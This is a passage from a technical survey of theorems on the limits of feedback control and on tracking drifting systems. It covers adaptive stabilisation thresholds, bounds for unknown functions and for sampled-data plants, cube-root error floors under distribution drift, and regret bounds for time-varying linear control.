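and M is positive only if the product on the right, leaving out M, is below 1. Guo (2019), in *Feedback and Uncertainty*, a lecture, attributes the discrete-time condition to a paper he published with Feng Xue in 2001. He points out that it differs from the condition for plants whose mode is visible, and that the difference shows how much feedback loses when it is not. In the two-mode example, a controller that could see the current mode would cancel A₁ or A₂ exactly, however far apart they were.

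### What failure in mean square means

A plant can fail these tests and still spend most of its time near zero. Suppose a coin toss picks the multiplier at each step, and A₁ and A₂ differ by 2.4, which is above the limit. A controller that always cancels A₁ leaves only noise at about half the steps and multiplies the state by 2.4 at the others. Eight of these multiplications in a row enlarge the state about 1,100-fold, so at about one step in 256 the state is at least a thousand times as large as the noise. Longer runs are rarer but enlarge the state more, and together they make its mean square infinite.

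Whether this counts as failure depends on how much harm a large excursion does. If the plant is a boiler that shuts itself down when it overheats, a user may accept one shutdown in a few hundred steps. But a quadratic cost, like the one Athans and colleagues used, gives so much weight to rare large excursions that no policy has a finite long-run cost. The failure is more severe in the next class of plants, where the output diverges to infinity instead of making occasional excursions.

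### A constant parameter that the controller learns too late

Guo's best-known limit concerns a plant that never changes. Its output follows

yₖ₊₁ = θf(yₖ) + uₖ + wₖ₊₁

where the controller observes y and knows the function f, which grows like |y| to the power b when y is large. It does not know the number θ, which is constant. In Guo's version, θ and the noise are Gaussian. If b is below 4, an ordinary adaptive law works. The controller estimates θ by least squares and chooses the input that would cancel θf(y) if the estimate were exact. The excess output, which a controller that knew θ would have removed, then adds up over T steps to a sum of squares that grows only like log T. If b is 4 or more, then under every feedback law there is a positive probability that the output grows to infinity, faster than exponentially.

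The number 4 comes from a race between learning and growth. Suppose that f(y) is |y|^b and the noise is typically about 1. An output of size |yₖ₋₁| reveals θ to within about 1/|yₖ₋₁|^b, because the noise in the reading is divided by |yₖ₋₁|^b. At the next step, the plant multiplies the remaining error by |yₖ|^b, so the input misses by about

|yₖ₊₁| ≈ (|yₖ|/|yₖ₋₁|)^b

Let ℓ be the logarithm of |y|, which is roughly its number of digits. Then

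ℓₖ₊₁ ≈ b(ℓₖ − ℓₖ₋₁)

For ℓ to grow by a constant factor z at each step, z must satisfy z² − bz + b = 0, which has real solutions only when b is at least 4. When b is smaller, ℓ oscillates, so it eventually stops rising and falls. At b = 4, the solution is z = 2, so the number of digits doubles at every step.

When b is 4, the outputs are therefore 10, 100, 10⁴ and 10⁸. The first three determine θ to within 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. The estimate converges extremely fast, but the misses still grow because the plant multiplies these errors by 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and 10³², producing misses of 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶.

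### Why no law escapes

Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, found the same limit for noise that never exceeds a known bound w, so the failure does not require the rare, very large values that Gaussian noise takes. A law that keeps the output bounded for every θ in a given interval and every such noise sequence exists if and only if b is below 4.

Their impossibility proof limits how much any input can reduce the next output. Suppose the data allow θ to be anywhere in an interval of width D. Then θ|y|^b can be anywhere in an interval of width D|y|^b, which the input can only shift. The best choice is to centre it on zero, but if θ is in the top quarter of its interval, the next output is still at least D|y|^b/4 before noise. The new reading narrows the interval for θ, but because the noise may be anything between −w and w, some readings leave an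 interval at least w/|y|^b wide. The same argument then applies to this smaller interval and the new, larger output.

Li and Xie always keep the part of the interval that gives a large output, which produces nested intervals that share at least one value of θ. With θ fixed at that value and a suitable noise sequence within the bound, the output grows forever. Each output is at least 8/w times the previous one raised to the power √b, so for b = 4 it is at least 8/w times the square of the previous output. The argument requires b to be at least 4 and the first output to be large enough.

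Without noise there is no such limit, because a single reading gives θ exactly. Li and Xie cite a 1994 controller by Ioannis Kanellakopoulos that stabilises the noise-free plant for any b. Their theorem implies that when b is 4 or more, bounded noise can destabilise the plant under this controller, however small the bound. They regard this as a general weakness of noise-free studies, which can't show whether a controller would still work with noise.

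For b below 4, the guarantee is only that the output stays bounded. Li and Xie's own controller estimates θ from the reading that followed the largest earlier output, because noise affects that estimate least. The table shows how large the output can get under this controller with worst-case noise of size at most 1, when the first two outputs are 10 and 100.

| Observation | b = 3 | b = 3.9 | b = 4 |
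|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 8,000 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 4 | about 2 | about 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ |
| 9 | about 1 | about 10¹³⁷ | 10⁵¹² |
| 11 | about 1 | about 1 | 10²⁰⁴⁸ |

The plant with b = 3.9 is stabilisable, but before it is stabilised its output can grow larger than any physical system could withstand. A plant well below the threshold may therefore be uncontrollable in practice, and the exact threshold matters less than the collapse in performance as b approaches it.

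The limit exists only because the controller acts at intervals. According to Li and Xie, if the controller could observe and act continuously, a feedback that grows faster than the plant's nonlinearity would stabilise the plant for any b, because it would correct each error before the plant had time to amplify it.

### More unknowns, lower limits

The threshold falls if the controller also has to learn how strongly its own input acts. In *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization*, Li and Guo replace u by θ₂u, where θ₂ is a second unknown constant in an interval that excludes zero. The plant is then stabilisable if and only if b is below 3. The controller needs two informative readings to separate the two unknowns, and the miss can be as large as a constant times (|yₖ|/|yₖ₋₁|)^(b+1). The exponent b + 1 replaces b in the earlier condition, so b + 1 must be below 4.

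Several unknown terms in the plant have a similar effect. For a plant with the terms θ₁y^b₁ + θ₂y^b₂, where b₁ is larger than b₂, Guo's survey gives the polynomial

P(z) = z³ − b₁z² + (b₁ − b₂)z + b₂

and if P is negative anywhere between 1 and b₁, no feedback law can stabilise the plant. With a cubic and a quadratic term, P(z) is z³ − 3z² + z + 2, which is negative between about 1.62 and 2. Feedback could cope with either term alone, because both exponents are below 4, but not with both. If the second term is linear instead of quadratic, P stays positive and the theorem does not apply.

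Guo notes that, for any b₁ above 1, feedback cannot stabilise the system if there are enough unknown parameters. If all that is known about the plant's function is that it grows like some power above 1, there may therefore be no feedback law that stabilises it. This leaves open what feedback can do when the function is unknown but grows no faster than linearly.

### An unknown function

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, answered that question for the plant

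yₖ₊₁ = f(yₖ) + uₖ + wₖ₊₁

where f itself is unknown and the noise is bounded. They measure the uncertainty by a number L that limits how steep f can be on a large scale. The values of f at two points a distance d apart may differ by at most Ld plus a constant, which allows for jumps. Feedback can stabilise every plant in this class if L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. If L is equal to or above that number, then for every feedback law and every starting point there is a function in the class for which the output is unbounded.

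The law that works estimates f at the present output by using its value at the closest past output. If that output is not close enough for an accurate estimate, the controller aims the next output at the middle of the range of all past outputs, where it is most likely to have useful data.

The critical value follows from how fast that range can widen. Suppose the latest output has landed at a distance d beyond the old range, and the range including it is now B wide. The closest earlier output is d away, so the guess can be wrong by Ld, ignoring noise and jumps. The controller aims for the middle of the range, and the next output can therefore land Ld − B/2 outside it. As d is the amount by which the range has just widened, the widths follow

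Bₖ₊₁ = (L + ½)Bₖ − LBₖ₋₁

As with ℓ above, steady growth requires a real solution of z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0, which exists only if L is at least 3/2 + √2. With L = 3, a range that has grown from 1 to 2 goes on to 4, 8 and 16. With L = 2, the same range grows to 3 and then 3.5, but the next output falls inside it and it stops growing.

Feedback can stabilise a linear plant, f(y) = θy with θ unknown, whether θ is 3 or 100, because one informative reading determines f everywhere. When the form of f is also unknown, a reading determines f only near the output at that moment, so the controller has to guess again every time the output leaves the known range.

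Knowing more about the shape of f therefore helps. Xie and Guo prove that the critical value of L rises when f(−x) = f(x), because each reading of f at x also applies at −x. The controller now aims for zero, and if Bₖ is the largest distance from zero so far, the next distance is at most L(Bₖ − Bₖ₋₁). This is the equation that gave the critical exponent above, so the critical value of L is 4.

Plants with a longer memory are harder. Zhang and Guo (2002), in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, study plants in which f depends on the last p outputs. According to Guo's survey, no law can stabilise the whole class if

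L + ½ ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1))

For p = 1, the inequality is again L ≥ 3/2 + √2. It rules out a stabilising law for any L above about 1.8 when p = 2, and above about 1.4 when p = 3. When p is above 1 and the inequality does not hold, the survey leaves open whether a stabilising law exists.

### Sampling too slowly

In these discrete-time models, the interval between observations is part of the growth rate, but in Guo's sampled-data plant from the first section it is a separate parameter, h. The plant's state x changes at the rate f(x) + u, where f is unknown but |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c, and the controller measures x every h seconds. A single law can stabilise every such plant if Lh is below log 4, and no law can if Lh exceeds 7.53.

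Without control, the state takes at least about (log 2)/L seconds to double, so the condition that Lh is below log 4 requires the controller to observe at least once every two doubling times. The other condition means that no feedback law can stabilise the system if the interval exceeds about 10.9 doubling times. Over an interval that long, the uncontrolled state can grow roughly 1,900-fold.

A controller that learns nothing can stabilise the system when Lh is below log 4, about 1.39. Suppose it uses u = −Lx and has just measured the state at 1. The input then stays at −L until the next measurement. If f pushes the state upwards as hard as it can, it exactly cancels the input and the state stays at 1, but a slightly stronger input would make the state shrink. If f pushes downwards equally hard, the state falls to zero after (log 2)/L seconds and reaches −1 after the same time again. The overshoot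 is therefore as large as the original deviation at h = (log 4)/L, and smaller at any shorter interval. For Lh between 1.39 and 7.53, the question is how much a controller can gain by using more than the latest measurement.

Guo's theorem also gives a minimum growth rate when stabilisation is impossible. If Lh exceeds 7.53, then for every feedback law there is a function f for which the state, starting at zero, is at least (Lh/2)^(k−1) times ch after k samples. With Lh = 8, this lower bound quadruples with each sample and exceeds 260,000 times ch after ten. Ren, Cheng and Guo published further results on the limits of sampled-data feedback in 2014.

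### How far the limits reach

These are narrow classes of plant. In almost all of them, the state is a single number that the controller observes exactly, and the input adds directly to it. Real plants have many variables, sensors with errors, and inputs that act late or only indirectly, so the exact thresholds do not apply to them.

The impossibility half of each theorem still applies to any wider class of plants that contains the theorem's own, because a law that stabilised every plant in the wider class would also stabilise every plant in the narrower one. For example, a constant parameter is a drifting parameter with zero drift, so no law can stabilise every plant of Guo's form with b at 4 or more if the parameter may also drift, however slowly. Nor can any law keep the state of the two-mode plant within one fixed bound for every possible sequence of A₁ and A₂ if they differ by 2 or more.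 Such a law would also keep the mean square bounded when coin flips determine the sequence, which is impossible.

The reasoning works only in this direction, and the limits for a wide class imply little about an individual plant in it. The theorems on unknown functions and on sampling show that every law fails to stabilise some plant, but that plant may differ from law to law. Someone who knew f could control any one of these plants, at least in the discrete-time case, where subtracting f(y) from the input leaves only noise. By contrast, no law can stabilise the two-mode plant or the plant with redrawn parameters, even if the controller knows all the plant's statistics.

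A theorem may also no longer apply to a plant once more is known about it. Xie and Guo observe that every bounded function has L = 0 on their measure, so if a plant's own motion can never exceed some limit, stability is trivial and the remaining question is how accurately feedback can steer it. Many real plants saturate in this way. Guo described a different difficulty with social and economic systems in his 2019 lecture. Their members may have their own objectives, and he suggested that such systems may not fit the traditional framework of control theory or game theory.

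## The smallest error any estimator can reach under drift (1991–2024)

Guo's theorems limit what feedback can do with an unknown plant. Learning theorists have proved similar limits on how accurately anyone can estimate a changing plant. The earlier formulas for tracking error describe particular estimators, or assume that the parameters follow a random walk with known statistics. They do not settle whether another estimator could do much better when the user knows only how fast the system may drift. Theorems from learning theory show that any improvement is at most a constant factor.

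### A target that moves between examples

The problem first appeared as one of sorting items into two classes. Helmbold and Long's *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991) models a learner that receives a random item at each step, predicts its label and then finds out the correct one. The labeling rule may change between steps, but the old and new rules can disagree on at most a fraction Δ of items. Their *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994) compares the learner to Rip van Winkle, who woke after 20 years out of step with the world, and asks how long one can nap before losing touch. Without a limit on Δ, an adversary could choose at random before each item between a rule that labels everything 1 and a rule that labels everything 0, and every learner would be wrong half the time.

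Helmbold and Long's algorithm keeps only the most recent m examples and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. The difficulty depends on the VC dimension d of the class of possible rules, which is the largest number of items that these rules can label in every possible combination. Ignoring logarithms, m examples of a fixed rule reduce the error to about d/m, but a rule that drifts by Δ per example can move by mΔ over those m examples. The two are equal when m is √(d/Δ), which gives an error of about √(dΔ). A learner that tolerates an error of ε can therefore follow a drift of about ε²/d per example. Helmbold and Long proved that their algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. They also proved that for two geometric classes, half-spaces and boxes, no algorithm can follow a drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power.

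In that model, every label is correct. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) also lets the joint distribution of items and labels change, so labels can be noisy and even the best rule can make mistakes. The error from having only m examples then shrinks as √(d/m), as it does when one averages noisy readings. Setting this equal to the drift error mΔ gives an error of about (dΔ)^(1/3), so keeping the error near ε requires a drift of at most about ε³/d.

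*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proved that a learner cannot in general come within ε of the best rule if the drift exceeds a constant times ε³/d, but can if the drift is smaller than this by a logarithmic factor. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) removed the logarithmic factor. With d = 10 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the allowed drift is of order 0.001 per example if the labels are noise-free and 0.0001 if they are noisy.

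### The floor for k outcomes

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, study how to estimate a probability distribution that changes between samples. For example, the weighting of a ten-sided die might shift slightly between independent throws, and the task is to estimate the present probability of each face from all the throws so far. They measure both drift and error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. An error of 0.2 means that for some set of faces, such as the even ones, the estimate is off by 20 percentage points. The distance between consecutive distributions is at most Δ.

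A simple estimator counts how often each of the k faces came up in the last r throws. Its average noise error is at most ½√(k/r). The throws in the window are about r/2 steps old on average, so its lag error is at most about rΔ/2. The sum of these bounds is smallest when r is (k/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it is about 0.94(kΔ)^(1/3).

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the minimax error, which is the expected error of the best possible estimator in the worst case that the drift limit allows, is of order (kΔ)^(1/3). A simple count over a window of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) samples reaches this order, so more elaborate estimators can improve on it only by a constant factor. The theorem extends the cube root found in the scalar calculation for steady drift, which covered one family of estimators, to all estimators.

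For the ten-sided die, the formulas without their constant factors give:

| Drift per throw (Δ) | Best window, in throws | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 4,600 | about 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | about 215 | about 0.2 |
| 0.01 | about 46 | about 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Halving the error requires a drift eight times slower. To reach an error of 0.01, the drift must be no more than about one ten-millionth per throw, and the window must be 100,000 throws. The smallest reachable error depends only on the product kΔ, so a die with a hundred faces has to drift ten times more slowly than one with ten faces to allow the same accuracy.

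### Two histories with different endings

The proof that no estimator can do better uses histories that produce similar records but end in different places. The simplest case is a coin (k = 2) that was fair until 63 tosses ago. In one history, the probability of heads has since risen by 0.001 at every toss and is now 0.563. In the other, it has fallen by the same amount each time and is now 0.437. Only the last 63 tosses help to tell the histories apart, because all earlier tosses have the same distribution in both. Even the best test, which gives later tosses more weight, picks the wrong history about 28% of the time.

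Any estimate's distances from the two endings add up to at least 0.126, so its expected error, averaged over the two histories, is at least 0.28 × 0.126, or about 0.036. For comparison, the frequency of heads in the last 63 tosses has an error of at most about 0.095.

The argument gives the highest floor when the drift lasts about as long as the best window. If the coin started to drift only 30 tosses ago, the histories are harder to tell apart, but they end only 0.06 apart, and the floor falls to about 0.026. If it started 200 tosses ago, they end 0.4 apart, but the best test picks the wrong history less than once in a thousand times.

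For k outcomes, Mazzetto and Upfal start with equal probabilities and group the outcomes in pairs. During the last stretch of the record, each pair either stays as it is or slowly shifts probability from one member to the other. A ten-sided die has five pairs and so 32 possible histories. Only about one throw in five lands on a given pair, so evidence about each pair builds up slowly. More outcomes slow it further, which raises the smallest reachable error. Mazzetto and Upfal then use Assouad's lemma, a standard result, to add up the unavoidable errors over the pairs.

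The constants in the proof were chosen for convenience. For the ten-sided die at Δ = 0.001, the proof guarantees only that the floor is at least about 0.002. Letting each pair drift one way or the other, as in the coin example, gives a lower bound of about 0.06. The counting estimator achieves an error of 0.20, so the true floor is between about 0.06 and 0.20.

Such histories can also recur throughout a record, so an estimator cannot count on doing well most of the time. Mazzetto and Upfal show this by letting the probabilities drift away from equality and back again in successive blocks, each about 430 throws long for this die. Earlier blocks give no information about which pairs will shift in the next one, so the estimator has to start again each time. Its average error over an arbitrarily long record is still of order (kΔ)^(1/3).

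### When the drift nears 1/k

The theorem requires the best window to contain more than k samples, so Δ must be below about 1/k. At Δ = 0.1, the best window for the ten-sided die is ten throws, enough to see each face once on average. But the die can change completely in ten throws, because 10 × 0.1 = 1 is the largest possible distance between two distributions. A window in which the die stays roughly the same therefore has too few throws to show how it is weighted.

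The formula then gives an error of 1, which is uninformative because ignoring the throws and assuming that all faces are equally likely is never off by more than 0.9. Raising the drift limit further cannot reduce the worst-case error, because it only adds possible histories. At Δ = 1, the die can be certain to land on one face and then switch to another before the next throw, so no estimator can guarantee an expected error below 0.9.

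Estimates gradually become useless as Δ approaches 1/k. For k = 10, the error guarantee for the best window is 0.44 at Δ = 0.01, a tenth of the limit. The best window guarantees the probabilities to within 0.1 only when Δ is below roughly 0.0001, a thousandth of the limit.

A quantity that can take any value has infinitely many outcomes, so the limit 1/k would allow no drift. Mazzetto and Upfal prove a separate theorem for densities that vary smoothly, where each sample also gives information about nearby values. They use a different distance, the square root of the integrated squared difference between the densities. If the density has one derivative, in the sense of their theorem, the smallest error any estimator can reach when the drift is Δ per sample is of order Δ^(1/4). For smoother densities, the order approaches Δ^(1/3). At Δ = 0.001, Δ^(1/4) is about 0.18 and Δ^(1/3) is 0.1.

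### Change that goes nowhere

The cube-root law describes the worst case under a limit on each step. A system can change just as much at every step and still be easy to estimate if its changes do not accumulate. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a distribution in which a share 1 − Δ of the probability never moves, while the remaining Δ is redistributed among the k outcomes at every step. The distribution can change by as much as Δ in one step, but it never differs from any earlier distribution by more than Δ, so the estimator should keep all its old samples.

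With ten outcomes and Δ = 0.01, the cube-root law gives an error of about 0.46 and a window of 46 samples. Keeping every sample reduces the noise error to about Δ after roughly 100,000 samples, so the error is of order 0.01. Someone who knew only the limit on drift per step would discard nearly all of the useful data.

Their theorem covers such cases because, instead of a limit on each step, it accepts any limits on how far the distribution may have been from its present state 1, 2, 3 or more steps ago, provided that these limits grow without sudden jumps. The best window is the longest one whose oldest sample is no further from the present than √(k/r), and the floor is of the same order as √(k/r). For example, if the distance grows only with the square root of the time elapsed, as in a random walk, then with k = 10 and a limit of 0.001 on the first step, the best window is about 3,200 samples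 and the floor about 0.06, compared with 215 samples and 0.2 when the steps may all go in the same direction.

The smallest reachable error depends on how far the system can move from its present state in the time it takes to collect enough samples. The speed of change per step is therefore not enough to show that a system is hard to estimate. This limit applies only when nobody can predict the direction of the drift, so a system that follows a trend is a separate case.

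### Choosing the window from the data

Users rarely know Δ, let alone the distances between past distributions and the present one. They cannot estimate these distances directly, because each distribution produces only one sample. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) avoids this difficulty by assuming several samples from each distribution.

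Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without estimating the drift. The algorithm starts with the latest sample and keeps doubling the window, comparing the estimate from the last r samples with the estimate from the last 2r. When the two differ by more than four times a bound on the noise error for r samples, it stops and uses the last r samples.

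Noise alone produces a large difference between the estimates from the last r and last 2r samples only with a small probability that the user sets. Otherwise, a large difference means that at some time within the last 2r samples, the distribution was further from its present state than the noise bound. Any longer window includes that time, so it cannot guarantee a much smaller error than the current window. If the difference is small, doubling the window reduces the error from noise by at least as much as the drift may have increased the error from lag. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, apart from a small added term.

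The additional term arises because the algorithm has to be right about every window it tries. It tries only about log r of them, so the term grows with log log r. In practice the constant factors increase the error more. Suppose a ten-sided die drifts steadily in one direction by 0.00001 per throw, and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure. The best window is about 2,900 throws and gives an error of at most 0.044. But the threshold allows so much for noise that the difference between the two estimates does not exceed it until the window reaches 32,768 throws, when the error is about 0.17.

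The adaptive algorithm benefits when the drift is slower than feared. If the distribution does not change at all, the window grows to cover at least half the record, and the error keeps falling as the record lengthens. The algorithm also benefits when changes reverse each other instead of accumulating. Mazzetto and Upfal describe a labelling rule that changes on exactly a fraction Δ of items at nearly every step, but always alternates between the same two small regions. A learner that relied on the limit on drift per step would keep about Δ^(−2/3) examples, or 100 if Δ is 0.001, and could guarantee an error only of order 0.1. With a long enough record, the adaptive algorithm's error is of order 0.001.

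For classifiers of VC dimension d, Mazzetto and Upfal prove a worst-case lower bound that applies to any algorithm, adaptive or not. Given any sufficiently small limits on how far past distributions are from the current one, there is a sequence of distributions within those limits for which the algorithm's error is of the order of the floor with probability at least 1/8.

The algorithm needs a noise bound in advance, so for a die it has to know the number of faces. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, points out that this is often unrealistic, for example when an online retailer's range of products changes over time. The general bound √(k/r) is also too pessimistic when a few outcomes account for most of the probability. If ten products out of a thousand make up 99% of sales, the bound after a thousand sales is 1, while the actual noise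 error is at most about 0.11.

Mazzetto's algorithm estimates the noise error from the samples by adding up the square roots of the observed frequencies and dividing by √r. This estimate does not shrink at a known rate as the window grows, so comparing r only with 2r is not enough. The algorithm compares each new window with all the earlier ones it has kept, and skips any window whose noise estimate is no lower than theirs. It stops when the new window's estimate of the distribution differs from an earlier window's by more than three times the earlier noise error plus the new one. It needs no advance knowledge of the outcomes, whose number may change or be infinite. Its error is again within a constant factor of the best window's, plus a term involving the logarithm of a logarithm, which Mazzetto attributes to not knowing whether the distribution is drifting.

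## Predictable and unpredictable change (2022–2026)

The cube-root lower bound on tracking error applies when the direction of a system's drift is unpredictable. Predictability also matters for control, and several recent theorems show how much by bounding a learner's regret, its extra cost over the best fixed policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, the learner's average cost per step approaches that of the best fixed policy, but if regret grows in proportion to T, the average stays higher by a fixed amount however long the learner runs.

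### A plant that changes without notice

Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, study linear plants of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + wₜ

Before the run begins, an opponent chooses the matrices A and B, the disturbance w and the cost function for every step. After each input, the controller sees the new state and the cost function for that step, but never A, B or w. The plant must settle without control, or the controller must already have a feedback that makes it settle. The theorems therefore concern the cost of control, not whether the loop stays stable.

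The benchmark policies compute each input as a fixed weighted sum of recent disturbances. They have an advantage because they use the disturbances directly, while the learner has to infer them.

Minasyan and colleagues measure change by system variability. At each time step, they list how strongly the state responds to the latest input, the one before it and so on. System variability is the average squared distance of this list from its mean over the period, and σ is its square root. If the response to an input switches between 0.9 and 1.1, σ is 0.1, whether the switches follow a regular pattern or a coin toss.

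They prove that for any σ up to 1/8, there are random sequences with average variability of at most σ² on which every algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times Tσ. On these sequences, expected regret per round stays above a fixed multiple of σ however much data the algorithm sees.

### Where the surcharge comes from

In the construction, one component of the state is βu − ω. The strength β of the input takes a new random value between 1 − σ and 1 + σ at every step, and a coin toss sets the disturbance ω slightly above or below 1. The learner is penalized for the squares of this component and of the input u, so it does best with u near ½. One step later, it must also match ω with a second input and is penalized for the size of the mismatch.

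The benchmark policy has access to ω and matches it exactly, but the learner observes only βu − ω. With σ = 0.1, the two possible values of ω in the proof differ by about 0.008, while βu varies between 0.45 and 0.55. More than 90% of the time, the observation is equally consistent with both values, and knowing all the statistics of the plant does not help. The learner could observe ω exactly by setting u to zero, but this roughly doubles the loss from the first component, from about 0.5 to about 1 per step.

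The penalty would disappear if β alternated in a known order, because the learner could then subtract βu and find ω. System variability would be just as high, so it does not distinguish predictable from unpredictable change.

The extra cost also depends on the cost function. If the function uses the absolute size of the mismatch, the extra cost is proportional to σ. If it uses the squared mismatch, the proof gives only a constant times Tσ².

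In this example, learning about each change afterwards is also enough to remove the extra regret caused by the plant's variation. *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gradu, Hazan and Minasyan, 2020) studies plants whose matrices A and B the controller learns immediately after each input. The controller can then calculate the disturbance by subtraction. The paper compares the learner's cost on every interval of the record with that of the best policy for that interval. The largest excess is called the adaptive regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm keeps this to about the square root of the best policy's total cost. Each step costs at most 1, so over a million steps the regret is of order 1,000 or less, however much the plant varies.

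Learning how a system has changed after the fact is not always enough to control it well. Minasyan and colleagues describe a plant whose state keeps a fraction ρ of its value at each step, while a coin toss decides whether the input pushes it up or down. A single disturbance moves the state to 1, and the cost at each step is the square of the state. A policy chosen in hindsight pushes in the right direction immediately, so its total cost is 1. A learner that must act before each toss cannot reduce the average state, so its expected total cost is at least 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 50 when ρ is 0.99. Learning the result of each toss afterwards would not help, just as a controller gains nothing from learning the mode of the coin-toss plant one step late. When ρ = 1, the expected cost grows in proportion to T, but Gradu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that disturbances die out.

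### What slow and fast change cost

Minasyan and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to their lower bound. It divides time into short blocks and, in a few chosen at random, replaces its usual inputs with random ones to measure how the plant responds. In the other blocks it acts as though its estimates were exact. It forms these estimates by combining several copies of one estimator, started at different times, and gives more weight to the copies that have predicted better.

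Over any interval of n steps, the regret is at most of order nσ + T^(2/3), where σ is now the variability within that interval. The first term matches the lower bound. The second is the regret due to learning, which would remain even if the plant never changed. It averages about 0.1 per step over a thousand steps and 0.01 per step over a million, so over a million steps, variation with σ below about 0.01 adds less regret than learning does.

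Suppose a plant's response to its input varies at random by 0.001 around a fixed mean for a million steps. Ignoring constant factors, the variation adds about 1,000 to the bound on regret and learning adds 10,000, so the controller loses little by treating the plant as constant. Suppose instead that the response rises by a millionth at every step. It changes a thousand times more slowly, but it ends up 1 higher than it began, so σ over the whole record is 0.29 and the bound is about 300,000.

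Comparing the learner with a new policy in each fifth of the record reduces the total bound to about 110,000. Much finer divisions do not help, because the T^(2/3) term applies in full to every interval, so the bound is uninformative for intervals shorter than about 10,000 steps. The paper also proves a related limit for estimation when each observation carries a penalty. No algorithm can keep its regret well below the length of every interval at once, because observing often enough to notice changes within short intervals adds too much penalty over long ones.

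Regret can grow more slowly than T despite large variability if it is measured against a different benchmark. Suppose every policy in a class sets the input to a fixed multiple of the current state and keeps the changing plant stable. A learner can then try these policies in turn and shift towards those that perform better, without ever identifying the plant. For a plant with one state and one input, the regret grows like T^(7/8), so the average regret takes about 100 million steps to fall to order 0.1 a step. With two states and two inputs, it takes about 10¹⁴ steps.

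### Plants that change in jumps

Many plants stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly, as when a part fails. *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control* (Muthirayan, Du and colleagues, 2022) measures change by Γ, the number of times the plant changes. Its controller adds a small random perturbation to every input and estimates the plant separately in successive test periods. If the latest estimate differs from an earlier one by more than a threshold, the controller treats the plant as changed and restarts its main estimator. Otherwise it keeps all the data since the last restart.

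Its regret is of order Γ^(1/5)T^(4/5) relative to the best policy that may switch whenever the plant changes. The exponents come from balancing three sources of regret. Perturbations of size s add about s per step. Testing for N steps gives an estimate of the plant with an error of about 1/(s√N). If the controller takes about N steps to detect each of the Γ changes, it uses an outdated model for a share ΓN/T of the time. Setting the three equal gives s = (Γ/T)^(1/5) and N = 1/s⁴. With ten changes in a million steps, s is 0.1, each test period lasts 10,000 steps and each source adds about 0.1 per step.

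When the plant jumps Γ times, the algorithm of Minasyan and colleagues has a regret of order ΓT^(2/3) against the same switching policy. The two guarantees compare as follows over a million steps, without constants and logarithms:

| Number of changes | Change-point method | Minasyan and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 1,000,000 |
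| 1,000 | 250,000 | no useful limit |

The change-point method needs more information, since its user has to know Γ in advance and the controller has to see each disturbance after acting. Muthirayan and colleagues argue that seeing the disturbances does not make the plant much easier to identify, because of measurement noise and the changes themselves. But seeing them removes the difficulty behind the linear lower bound, which was that the learner could not work out ω. Their proof also covers only certain combinations of plants and costs.

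In their simulations, the method did better than the estimator of Minasyan and colleagues. It did better in one setting than a simpler scheme that replaces its estimate after every test period, and about equally well in another. But the simulations generated new plant matrices at every step, so they did not test the rare jumps for which the method is most useful.

### Total movement

Stability proofs often use a third measure, the sum of the sizes of the parameter's changes. *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters* (Bartos, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) combines an LMS estimator, confined to a known set of possible parameters, with a controller that treats the latest estimate as exact and permanent. It proves that the squares of the state add up to at most a constant times the parameter's total movement, plus similar terms for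 the disturbances and the initial errors. The proof does not need persistent excitation, but it requires a small enough step size and a small enough set of possible parameters.

The three measures rank the same histories differently, as these examples of a single parameter over a million steps show.

| History | Spread around the mean (σ) | Number of changes | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss puts it 0.001 above or below its mean at each step | 0.001 | about 500,000 | about 1,000 |
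| One jump of 1 halfway through | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A steady rise of 0.000001 a step | 0.29 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

None of them accounts for predictability. A steady rise of 0.001 a step would have the same total movement as the coin tosses, even though an observer could learn to predict the rise but not the tosses.

### Learning the rate of change

An ordinary estimator lags behind a steady trend because it adjusts only in response to prediction errors. Once the lag is constant, its estimates change at the same speed as the parameter, so they give the correct speed even though each one is wrong.

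Chengzhi Yuan and Mingxi Zhou's learner in *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters* (October 2026) uses this fact. It works in continuous time and compares the current estimate θ̂(t) with the estimate a short time h earlier. A filter smooths the difference into an estimate v̂ of the speed:

τ dv̂/dt = −v̂ + (θ̂(t) − θ̂(t − h))/h

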